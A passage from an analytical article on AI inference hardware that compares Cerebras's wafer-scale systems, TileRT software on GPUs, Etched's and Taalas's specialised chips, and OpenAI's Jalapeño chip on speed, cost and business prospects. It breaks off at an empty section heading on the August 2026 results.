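where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose D is 0.1, an illustrative value. About 42% of the largest ordinary chips would then be perfect, and the factory could throw away or partly disable the rest. The WSE-3 covers 462 square centimetres, so it would have about 46 defects on average, and the chance of a perfect one would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

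### Keeping the wafer whole

Cerebras accepts the defects and limits how much silicon each one disables. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores and needs only 900,000 of them. Each core takes up about 0.05 square millimetres, so 46 scattered defects would disable an insignificant share of the wafer. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* estimates that a core on Nvidia's H100 takes up as much as 6.2 square millimetres, so a single defect there can disable more than a hundred times as much silicon.

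The wafer also needs a way to bypass defective cores. According to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, the first version had spare cores and links all over the wafer, so that a nearby spare could replace a defective core. For the WSE-3, Cerebras orders a separate set of masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch, to route around that batch's defects. Xie and colleagues report that nearly all the wafers end up in working systems, but the extra masks add considerably to the cost.

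The WSE-3 consists of 84 identical printed rectangles, in 12 rows of seven. Cerebras joins them into one network by running wires across the strips where a saw would normally cut. The wires line up only if every rectangle has exactly the same pattern, which makes it hard to connect the wafer to anything else. Circuits for outside connections are useful only at the wafer's edge, but Cerebras would have to print them in all 84 rectangles, most of which are not at the edge. The WSE-3 therefore exchanges only 150 gigabytes per second with the outside world, a sixth of the rate of a single Blackwell GPU over NVLink.

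The wafer is also difficult to power because it draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly 1 volt, a current of about 25,000 amperes. Cerebras places 84 power converters behind the wafer, one for each rectangle, so the current travels only a short distance. As the system heats up, the silicon and the circuit board expand at different rates, which can crack an ordinary package. To prevent this, Cerebras put a flexible connector between the silicon and the board and designed a copper cooling plate that can slide against the wafer.

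Cerebras's systems need nearly three times as much cooling water per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 racks, and the water must be colder. In Oklahoma, Cerebras runs a large chiller plant to supply its systems with water at about 21°C. Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45°C, so their operators can do without chillers for much of the year.

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts of a CS-3 and its companion memory server cost about $450,000. The wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of that, excluding the extra masks.

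### Speed for one user

The WSE-3 can read its memory at 21 petabytes per second, or 21 million gigabytes per second. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so Cerebras spreads its layers over four wafers. Each token passes through the wafers in turn, and only one of them works for a given user at any moment. The decoding formula gives

21,000,000 GB/s ÷ 140 GB per token = 150,000 tokens per second

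Eight H100s reading from memory in parallel could produce about 190 tokens per second at the same precision. The wafer has so much memory bandwidth that its arithmetic speed is the tighter limit, at about 110,000 tokens per second.

Real speeds are far lower. In 2024 Cerebras announced that Artificial Analysis had measured 2,100 tokens per second on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This was 16 times as fast as the best GPU service but about 2% of the wafer's limit. At that speed each token takes 476 microseconds. If Cerebras didn't use speculative decoding, the arithmetic takes about 9 microseconds of this and the links between wafers about 20. Most of the rest is probably spent moving intermediate results across the wafer and waiting for cores to finish each layer. A system with nearly 800 times the bandwidth of eight H100s can therefore be much less than 800 times as fast.

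### Models larger than one wafer

A Cerebras wafer has no HBM, and its outside connection is too slow to take HBM's place. Loading 140 gigabytes of weights at 150 gigabytes per second would take almost a second per token, so all the weights have to stay on the wafers.

Dividing a model by layers works because only small intermediate results travel between wafers. As with Groq's chips, keeping all the hardware busy takes several simultaneous users, at least four for the wafers running Llama 3 70B. The weights leave 36 gigabytes free for caches, enough for about 22 conversations of 10,000 tokens each at 8 bits per value.

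Larger models quickly become expensive to host. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits and would alone fill 19 wafers. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that the model needs about 20 wafers with a context of a million tokens and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Those 40 wafers would cost more than $20 million and draw a megawatt. For the price of 24 CS-3 systems, which have about 1 terabyte of SRAM in total, a buyer could buy five GB300 racks with a total of 100 terabytes of HBM.

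Long prompts make the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Nearly half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026. The largest model in full production on that service had 120 billion parameters.

OpenAI has since shown that frontier models can run on the wafers. In August it introduced an Ultrafast mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware about 14 times as fast as usual, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Xie and colleagues expected OpenAI to limit the context to 256,000 tokens instead of a million to save memory.

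### What the wafer gives up

In May, Xie and colleagues compared one wafer with about a million dollars' worth of other hardware, such as 16 Nvidia GPUs. The GPUs in the table are B200s.

| | One WSE-3 | 16 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 44 GB | 3,072 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 128 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 15,600 | 80,000 |

Per dollar, the wafer has about 160 times the bandwidth, but a fifth of the arithmetic speed and a seventieth of the memory. Cerebras advertises a much higher speed of 125,000 trillion operations per second, which assumes that the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications because the weights are zero. Xie and colleagues divide this speed by eight to get the figure in the table. Nvidia's sparse figures assume only a twofold speedup from skipping zeros.

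At 25 kilowatts, the wafer has about 175 times the H100's memory bandwidth per watt, but it can do only about 0.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, less than half the H100's 1.4 trillion. Training depends much more on arithmetic than decode does, because it uses each weight for many tokens at once. Cerebras also markets the wafer for training, but the wafer's peak speed gives buyers little reason to choose it over GPUs for that work.

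Cost per token is harder to establish because InferenceX has not tested Cerebras's systems, but the company's gross margin gives some indication. It was 20% in the third quarter of 2026, well below the 35.7% analysts expected, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). At that margin, Cerebras charges 1.25 times what its products and services cost it to provide, compared with about four times for an Nvidia chip. Cerebras therefore has much less room than Nvidia to lower its prices, although building new data centres may also be holding its margin down.

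### The CS-4

The CS-4 holds three wafers in a rack. Each has the same design as the WSE-3, including its 44 gigabytes of memory, but runs at twice the clock speed. Each can read 43.2 petabytes per second, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026). In August, Xie and colleagues estimated that the CS-4 would give each user nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, compared with 2,000 for the CS-3, at a similar cost per wafer.

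Power draw has also almost doubled. A rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 per wafer, so Xie and colleagues expected performance per watt to improve slightly at best. Cerebras (2026) claims up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, but this figure is partly based on projections and applies to a "CS-4 solution" that can include other companies' chips for prefill.

Moving prefill, the processing of prompts, to other chips seems to help a great deal. Talpade (2026) reports in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that Cerebras produced five times as many tokens per megawatt, at the same speed, once AMD GPUs handled prefill. The company measured this gain itself, relative to its earlier systems rather than to GPUs. The gain suggests that the wafers had been using most of their energy on prompts, which GPUs process more efficiently.

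Cerebras also says the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters. Cerebras extrapolated this figure, but it is at least consistent with the speed of the links between wafers. At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 114 wafers. Direct links between CS-4 wafers take 2 microseconds, so passing a token through all the wafers would take about 230 of the 1,000 microseconds available per token.

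Adding memory will be harder. The first Wafer Scale Engine had 18 gigabytes of SRAM, the second 40 and the third 44. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so a newer manufacturing process would add little. To fit more memory, Cerebras would have to give up cores or bond a second wafer on top. It has shown a concept for a bonded wafer, but Xie and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to manufacture. The Gemma test of Nvidia's LPX suggests that Cerebras could also lose its lead in speed.

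### OpenAI's contract and the stock listing

Cerebras had few customers before 2026. Its revenue rose from $290.3 million in 2024 to $510 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1* attributes 62% of the 2025 revenue to MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and 24% to G42, an AI company also in the United Arab Emirates. G42 alone accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024. Cerebras reported a net profit of $87.9 million for 2025, but *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) gives an adjusted loss of $75.7 million.

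OpenAI then became by far Cerebras's most important customer. In December 2025 it agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity between 2026 and 2028 for more than $20 billion. It has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. Cerebras (2026) still gave the size of the deal as 750 megawatts in June, and the company's backlog of signed work rose only from $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $25.4 billion in mid-2026, so OpenAI had probably not used the option by then.

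OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants for 33.4 million shares at almost no cost. Most of the warrants take effect only as Cerebras delivers capacity. Xie and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could own as much as 12% of the company, and they count the warrants as a discount of up to about 10% on the contract.

Even this contract adds little to the world's computing power as it is usually measured, by peak speed. The contract's 750 megawatts could run at most about 17,000 CS-4 wafers, which draw 43 kilowatts each. Their combined peak 8-bit speed would match that of about 270,000 H100s, while Google received TPUs equivalent to about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Peak speed leaves out the wafers' great advantage in bandwidth.

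Cerebras went public in May 2026 at $185 a share. The Next Web reported that it raised $5.55 billion, and the company later gave the figure as $6.4 billion. The stock hit a record high on its first day of trading. By 11 November it had fallen 74% from that high and was about 45% below the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026).

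Cerebras's third-quarter revenue rose 55% from a year earlier to $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Cerebras now mostly rents out its systems, so it has to pay for them long before customers do. It expects core revenue, which excludes items such as the cost of customers' warrants, to be between $940 million and $960 million in 2026 and to triple in 2027, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026).

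New partners have also reduced Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI. It announced agreements with Oracle and Microsoft in November, and on 1 December a multiyear partnership with Nvidia, in which Nvidia's GB300 racks will process prompts and Cerebras's CS-3 systems will generate the answers. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) reported that Cerebras's shares rose to about $126 that morning, still almost a third below the offer price.

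### TileRT's speed on ordinary GPUs

GPU users have found a way to get much faster replies from the chips they already own. Conventional software loses time because it runs thousands of small programs one after another for each token, and each program writes its results to HBM for the next to read. These delays are small compared with the useful work in a large batch, but they take up most of the time when there is only one user.

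TileRT runs the whole decoding process as one program. Before the model starts, TileRT's compiler assigns separate groups of threads to load data, calculate and communicate, so that all three can happen at once. Intermediate results stay on the chip where possible. Whole GPUs can specialise too. For GLM-5.1, one GPU selects the relevant earlier tokens while the other seven do most of the attention calculations. Groq and Cerebras built similar ideas into their hardware.

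*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports tests of TileRT on eight B200s. The table gives TileRT's tokens per second for one user alongside the best results from conventional software on any Nvidia system.

| Prompt and answer length | TileRT, 8-bit | Conventional, 8-bit | Conventional, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 340 | 114 | 181 |
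| 1,000 and 1,000 tokens | 494 | 136 | 256 |

Shan and colleagues give a bandwidth limit of 3,047 tokens per second for 4-bit weights, which TileRT did not yet support. For 8-bit weights the limit is half that, 1,524 tokens per second, and TileRT reached 22% and 32% of it. Better software could still make GPUs considerably faster without changing the hardware.

These results weaken a common comparison between Cerebras's processors and GPUs. Nine days after the TileRT article, Xie and colleagues wrote that Blackwell GPUs could in theory reach at most 200 tokens per second per user, and concluded that the CS-4 was 20 to 40 times as fast. Their estimate for the CS-4, 4,000 tokens per second per user, is only 8 to 12 times TileRT's speeds, though these figures are for different AI models.

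TileRT's speed is expensive because the tested version serves only one request at a time on each set of eight GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates a cost of $1.84 per GPU-hour for the GB200, which uses the same GPU. At that price, generating 340 tokens per second costs about $12 per million output tokens, excluding prefill. TileRT also supports few models. A new attention method can invalidate much of the compiler's plan, which engineers then have to rework.

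### The case for reassignable hardware

Shan and colleagues argue that GPUs have an advantage that speed tests don't measure. An operator can divide the same GPUs among prefill, cheap bulk replies and, with TileRT, very fast replies, and can change the split from hour to hour. With specialised chips, the operator fixes the split when it orders them. If it buys too many, expensive machines sit idle, and if it buys too few, it has to turn away the customers who would pay most.

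Demand for prefill and decode has already shifted several times. Reasoning models increased decode work by producing long chains of thought. AI agents then reduced prefill work by reusing much of each prompt from the cache. Xie and colleagues doubt that any fixed ratio of prefill to decode hardware could remain right for the five or more years these systems last. Xiaomi and Z.ai have both used TileRT to offer a fast service on GPUs without buying specialised chips.

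The size of this advantage depends on how steady the demand for fast replies is. By SemiAnalysis's rough figures, a server with eight GPUs costs about $500,000, and TileRT dedicates all of it to one user. The 40 wafers running DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost at least $20 million but serve 256 requests at once, or about $80,000 per request. The wafer hardware would therefore cost less per user as long as it served more than about 40 requests at once on average, or 80 if each system cost $1 million. These are rough estimates for different models, and they leave out the speed each of the 256 users would get. They suggest that a large company with constant demand, such as OpenAI, has more reason to buy wafers than a smaller one with intermittent demand.

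There is some evidence that the demand will last. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was at first 2.5 times as fast, and SemiAnalysis itself spent 80% of its AI budget on that mode in April 2026.

Shan and colleagues concede that software cannot raise the limit set by HBM. They write that Cerebras can run a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token faster than any eight-GPU server can. At 4 bits, eight B200s could produce at most about 1,830 tokens per second without speculative decoding, while Cerebras reached 2,100 on such a model in 2024. They also expect some customers to keep paying for the highest speed available.

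Cerebras's partnership with Nvidia gives the operator some flexibility, because it can still reassign the GPUs that handle prefill. But the wafers are suited mainly to fast decode, so a buyer who orders too many has little other use for them.

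## Etched and Taalas, chips fixed to one architecture or one model

Groq's chips and Cerebras's wafers can run many kinds of neural network, though they suit some poorly. Two younger startups chose more specialized designs. Gavin Uberti, Robert Wachen and Chris Zhu founded Etched in California in 2022 to build a chip that would run only transformers. Taalas, which started in Toronto a year later, makes chips that each run a single model, because the model's weights are part of the circuit.

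### Etched's claim in 2024

In a 2024 post, *Etched Is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, Etched announced a chip called Sohu and said that a server with eight of them would replace 160 H100s. It said the server would run Llama 3 70B at more than 500,000 tokens per second, with 8-bit numbers, no sparsity, 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers. Etched calculated the H100's speed using Nvidia's inference software and estimated the speed of Blackwell, which was not yet on sale.

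Etched argued that GPUs devote very little of their silicon to matrix arithmetic. It counted 528 Tensor Cores on the H100, each with 512 multiply-and-add circuits, and assumed 10,000 transistors per circuit. That comes to 2.7 billion transistors, about 3% of the chip's 80 billion. Etched planned to remove most of the control logic, fill the space with arithmetic units and keep them busy more than 90% of the time, compared with about 30% on a GPU. But much of the rest of the H100 consists of caches, registers, memory controllers and links, which a transformer chip also needs.

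The 500,000 tokens per second must include the prompts, so the server would generate about 29,000 tokens of answers per second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so processing 500,000 tokens per second requires 8,750 trillion operations per second from each chip. If the figure covered only the answers, processing the prompts as well would raise this requirement 17-fold, to about 75 times the peak speed of an H100.

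At 90% utilisation, each Sohu would need a peak speed of about 9,700 trillion 8-bit operations per second, nearly five times the H100's. The H100s in the comparison would be running at about 22% of their peak. So the 20-fold gain combines about five times as much arithmetic hardware with about four times the utilisation. Nvidia could close part of the utilisation gap through software.

The test also suited a chip with a lot of arithmetic capacity. In Etched's example, each step processes one new prompt of 2,048 tokens and generates one token for each of 127 other users, so a single read of the weights serves 2,175 tokens. Coding agents take most of their prompts from a cache, so they would have given Sohu far fewer tokens to process per read, and memory bandwidth would probably have limited its speed. *New fast transformer inference ASIC Sohu by Etched*, an early reply, objected that a throughput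 figure means little without the chip's cost or the delay for each user.

Etched was open about its main risk. If another architecture replaced transformers, it wrote, "our chips will be useless".

### What Etched delivered in 2026

Etched announced a working chip on 30 June 2026 without mentioning Sohu or repeating the 20-fold claim. TSMC makes the chip on N4P, a version of its 5-nanometre process with 11% better performance than the original, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched launches with $800M in funding* (2026). Etched sells the chip in complete racks and had signed contracts worth more than $1 billion.

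Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes two other ideas that the design now depends on. The first is to run the arithmetic units at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. Halving the voltage cuts the energy of each switch to a quarter, but transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so the chip needs more of them for the same speed. That is a good trade if heat limits the chip more than area does. Etched says its chips can run at more than 80% of peak speed on trillion-parameter models without slowing down to cool.

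The second idea is a memory system that combines HBM with SRAM and lets all the chips in a cluster share it over fast links. Etched wants the capacity of HBM with decoding speeds closer to those of Groq and Cerebras.

Neither idea requires a chip that runs only transformers, and the new chip runs other models too. Etched (2026) lists Mamba among the models its systems run. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a compact summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token as a transformer does. In 2024, Etched named state-space models among the architectures that could make its chips useless. Kleiner Perkins, one of its investors, writes that the company's thesis widened from transformers to inference in general. Etched's original prediction that a transformer-only chip would give a 20-fold gain therefore remains untested.

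Etched shipped its first rack in July 2026 to the trading firm Jane Street, which had tested the hardware, according to *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026). Jane Street then led a funding round that valued Etched at $21 billion, about four times its valuation in December. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* that Jane Street was already an investor, so its order is weaker evidence than one from an outsider. Etched says that early customer tests showed state-of-the-art speed and power efficiency, but its announcements included no figures for tokens per second, price or power draw.

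GPUs had also improved greatly in those two years. Judging by peak 8-bit speed, a chip that matched 20 H100s on Etched's prompt-heavy test might have matched eight of Nvidia's GB300s. On Epoch AI's index for running agents, one GB300 equals about 25 H100s, so Sohu would have had no lead. Rubin's peak 8-bit speed, roughly 17,500 trillion operations per second, is well above the 9,700 trillion Sohu would have needed. These comparisons are per chip, and Etched's chips could still be cheaper or use less power.

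### How Taalas builds in the weights

A Taalas chip stores a model's weights in the pattern of its wiring, a form of memory called mask ROM, instead of rereading them from HBM. The factory sets the weights when it makes the chip, and nobody can change them afterwards.

Taalas has kept the details of its circuit secret, but one of its patents appears to describe a method that works only when the weights are very short numbers. Suppose each weight has 3 bits and so can take only eight values. The chip multiplies each input by all eight values once and sends the products along eight wires. Each weight is then a connection to one of those wires. If the input is 5 and a weight is 3, its connection leads to the wire carrying 15. The same eight multiplications serve every weight that uses this input. With 4-bit weights the chip would need 16 products, which is still practical, but with 8-bit weights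 it would need 256.

The transistor count of Taalas's first chip, the HC1, is consistent with such a design. The chip has 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, and holds a model with 8 billion weights. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, including the arithmetic and control circuits, while an ordinary SRAM cell uses six transistors to store a single bit.

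This removes the need for HBM, for the advanced packaging that connects it, and for moving weights between memory and processor. It also makes the chip much denser than earlier SRAM designs. A model with 70 billion weights would need nine chips at the HC1's density, compared with at least 304 of Groq's first chips.

The HC1 still needs some SRAM for data that changes, which includes the key-value cache and the small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, that let customers fine-tune the model. The cache is a serious constraint because a 10,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 8B needs about 655 megabytes of it at 8 bits per value, nearly three times the SRAM on Groq's first chip. A Hacker News commenter, dust42, expected the HC1 to suit mainly applications that need very fast replies and less than 10,000 tokens of context.

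### What the first chip achieved

In February 2026, Taalas introduced the HC1, a chip that runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, gave a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that the public demonstration ran typical questions at 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second. When asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot produced only an outline, which took 0.064 seconds.

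Taalas's lead depends on which chip it is compared with. Taalas claimed 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), while ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* uses the newer chip. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a Taalas contractor, puts Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens per second on the same model and Groq at about 600. With the model stored at 4 bits per weight, eight B200s could read it at most 16,000 times per second. A single HC1 roughly matches this theoretical limit.

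Bajic also claimed that the chip costs 20 times less to build and uses a tenth of the power. At about 200 watts and 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 uses 0.012 joules per token. An H100 serving one user uses more than a hundred times as much, but an H100 serving as many users as its memory allows could use only about twice as much. With 8-bit weights and conversations averaging 1,500 tokens, it could serve about 730 users and generate at most about 30,000 tokens per second, at 0.023 joules each. Real GPUs fall short of this ceiling, and the HC1 may do better if it can process several users' tokens at once. Still, the claimed tenfold power saving probably does not hold against a GPU serving many users at once, though each of those users would get only about 42 tokens per second.

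The HC1's answers are also worse than the original model's, because Taalas compressed the weights into a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. Bajic acknowledged "some quality degradations" and the contractor called the effect on quality clear, but neither gave a measurement. Speed comparisons with GPUs running the model at higher precision therefore overstate the HC1's advantage. The HC1's successor, the HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers, which should reduce the loss of quality.

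Taalas planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform in the spring and a frontier model on the HC2 in the winter. Bajic's colleagues told The Next Platform that an HC2 would hold up to 20 billion parameters and that a few tens of chips would be enough for models with trillions. But at 20 billion parameters per chip, a model with one trillion would need 50 chips and a model with two trillion would need 100.

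### AMD's purchase

AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026; Nichols, *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the price. In October, the deal was still awaiting regulatory approval and was expected to close by the end of the year, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

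AMD plans to use Taalas's chips alongside its own Instinct GPUs in its Helios racks, according to CBINEWS. The GPUs could hold the long caches that don't fit on a Taalas chip, much as Rubin GPUs do for Groq's processors. An operator could also run new models on the GPUs and order fixed chips only for models that have proved popular.

### How long a model must stay in use

A chip made for one model has to repay its design cost before customers move to another. The time this takes is

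days to break even = design and mask cost ÷ (saving per million tokens × millions of tokens per day)

Taalas spent $30 million on its first product, which heise online considers very little for a chip of this size. Suppose the model costs 25 cents per million tokens to run on GPUs, the Nebius expert's figure for Blackwell. If the fixed chip is "an order of magnitude" cheaper, as Taalas claims, it would save 22.5 cents per million tokens. At an illustrative volume of a trillion tokens a day, the operator would save $225,000 a day and recover the $30 million in about 133 days.

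The chips add little to this cost. Serving a trillion tokens a day would take about 680 HC1s running continuously. By dust42's rough estimate of $20 of silicon per billion parameters, the silicon for all of them would cost about $110,000 before defects and packaging. Volume therefore matters so much because of the design cost. At a tenth of the volume, breaking even would take more than three and a half years.

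But 25 cents is far too high for bulk work with a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and generates 30,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost about 2 cents, and a chip that generates them at a tenth of the cost saves only 1.8 cents. The table gives the break-even time at both GPU costs for a trillion tokens a day. The $5 million figure is an illustrative cost for putting a new model on an existing Taalas design, and $100 million is the top of the range that Etched gave in 2024 for a complete chip project.

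| Cost on GPUs per million tokens | $5 million | $30 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 22 days | 133 days | 444 days |
| 2 cents | 278 days | 4.6 years | 15 years |

A chip fixed to one model is a poor way to cut the cost of tokens that are already cheap, unless Taalas can add new models at very low cost. The chip makes more sense where customers want speeds that GPUs can deliver only at great expense, because it then saves much more per token.

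According to CBINEWS, only two of the Taalas chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, so the factory can reuse most of the masks, which keeps the cost of new models down. The savings are smaller for large models, because each of the 50 chips in a trillion-parameter system would hold different weights and need its own version of those two layers. At $1 million per version, again an illustrative figure, the masks for one model would cost $50 million. In mixture-of-experts models, most of the built-in circuits would also be idle at any moment.

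Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. With that time included, the 133-day example requires the model to stay popular for more than six months after its release. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when Taalas introduced the HC1.

Commercial models vary widely in how long they stay on sale. Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus for about 22 months, from March 2024 to January 2026, which would leave ample time to repay $30 million at the higher GPU cost. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API after less than five months. Many customers also move to a model's successor long before the developer withdraws it, so its time on sale overstates how long it is heavily used. The developer of an open model such as Llama cannot withdraw copies that others already hold, but users can still switch to another model.

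### Whether models change too fast

Nexithon Technologies objects that leading models now appear every few months, so a Taalas chip starts going out of date as soon as it works. A GPU bought for one model can run the next one the same day. An operator with fixed chips would have to discard them to switch models, and would face pressure to keep selling an old model after rivals had released better ones. LoRA adapters can adjust a model's style or teach it a narrow task, but they can't turn it into its successor.

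Etched replied in 2024 that architectures change much more slowly than models. GPT-2 and Llama 3 came out five years apart, but their designs were nearly identical except for size. Etched also expected training to become so expensive that developers would avoid risky new architectures. If a model cost $10 billion to run over its lifetime, a 1% saving would cover a chip project costing $50 million to $100 million.

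This argument supports a chip for transformers much better than a chip for one model, and even for transformers it has weakened since 2024. The transformer has lasted, but developers have changed its parts in ways that matter to hardware, such as using large numbers of experts and new forms of attention that use only some of the earlier tokens. Etched itself chose to support Mamba and "models of all shapes", presumably because it thought the savings from a transformer-only chip weren't worth the risk.

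The better argument for Taalas is that many uses don't need the newest model. A company that has tested a model for sorting documents or transcribing calls may prefer to keep it for years, and may value instant answers more than slightly better ones. Small open models suit these uses and fit on one chip. But they are also the cheapest models to run on GPUs, so Taalas's chips would save the least money on the models that customers are likely to keep longest.

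Google is reportedly developing a chip that would fix only part of Gemini's architecture in hardware (James, 2026, *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*). Google could then update Gemini's weights without making new chips. An earlier version of the project would have built the weights into the chip. Google's engineers project that the current version will produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the latest TPUs.

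Constantin's *Google Frozen chip* (2026) and other accounts also rely on press reports rather than an announcement from Google. Deccan Chronicle's *Google is Developing New Chip To Make Gemini More Efficient* (2026) adds that Google hopes to deploy the chip by 2028 and that its engineers have not decided how much to build into it. If the performance per watt of ordinary TPUs improves by 30% to 40% a year until then, the chip's projected lead would shrink to three to six times. The engineers would also have to predict in 2026 or 2027 which parts of Gemini's architecture will still be in use when the chip arrives.

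## OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is less specialised than Taalas's chips or the one Etched first proposed. It runs many kinds of language model, though OpenAI still needs other companies' chips to train them. OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom, which also works on Google's TPUs, handled the physical implementation and supplies the network switches. The manufacturer Celestica supplies the boards and racks.

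### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months. Both periods end at tape-out in November 2025, but the 16 months start when OpenAI began hiring the team. The nine months start with the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's circuits, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The shorter figure therefore leaves out the time spent assembling a team and choosing an architecture.

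| Milestone | Date | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring begins | Mid-2024 | 0 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | About 4 |
| First circuit code | About February 2025 | About 7 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| First published results | August 2026 | 25 |
| Planned start of deployment | End of 2026 | About 29 |
| Most of the first volume production | End of 2027 | About 41 |

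Neither figure is the time it takes to get a chip into service. In its June announcement, OpenAI also used the phrase "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong if production means making chips in volume.

### Memory close to the cores

Jalapeño has 216 gibibytes of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and reads it at 15.4 terabytes per second. On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory, but the data must pass through shared caches and a busy internal network. OpenAI instead divided Jalapeño's cores into 64 groups and gave each its own slice of the HBM, as Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes. Each slice holds about 3.4 gibibytes and provides 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

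To multiply by a large matrix of weights, the software stores one part of the matrix in each slice. Each group of cores reads its own part over a short path and calculates a partial result. A separate, fast network then combines the partial results. A second, more general network carries everything else, including traffic to other chips. This arrangement saves power and time as long as the software puts each weight and each part of the key-value cache in the right slice.

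The cores multiply matrices in systolic arrays, like Google's TPUs, but they also support smaller matrix shapes. Small arrays waste less of their capacity when a matrix does not divide evenly into blocks. The 600×600 matrix from Google's 2017 paper needs nine blocks on a 256×256 array, and its weights fill 61% of the cells in those blocks. On a 128×128 array, an illustrative size, it would need 25 blocks and fill 88% of the cells. The drawback is that a small array reuses each input fewer times.

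Jalapeño's cores are also unusual because they have caches and can execute instructions out of order, so they do other work while they wait for data. Most accelerators rely on software to move data into local memory at set times, and Groq's compiler plans every cycle in advance. Jalapeño's cores depend on prefetching, or requesting data before the program needs it. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that this is less predictable than software-controlled transfers. OpenAI uses Codex, its coding agent, to search for the best prefetching pattern for each calculation.

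### One chip for every phase

Nvidia and Cerebras increasingly give prefill and decode to different chips. OpenAI decided to use Jalapeño for both, and for the small draft model that predicts tokens in speculative decoding. Each phase needs a different mix of arithmetic, memory and networking, so the chip switches off the parts a phase does not need.

Suppose an operator has 100 chips and assigns 50 to prefill and 50 to decode. If the work shifts to 30% prefill and 70% decode, the decode chips become the bottleneck and 29 of the prefill chips sit idle. If all the chips can do both jobs, none sits idle waiting for the right kind of request, and the operator doesn't have to move each conversation's key-value cache between chips. Shan and colleagues concede that separate pools can still work better where demand is large and predictable, and both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain a lot from them.

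The chips also need fast links to one another. A Jalapeño rack holds 128 chips, each with 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the others over Ethernet. Sixteen racks can form a system of 2,048 chips, with 200 gigabytes per second per chip for traffic between racks. Shan and colleagues say networking accounts for only about 10% of the system's cost, and they think the system is large enough for models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters.

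### The August 2026 results

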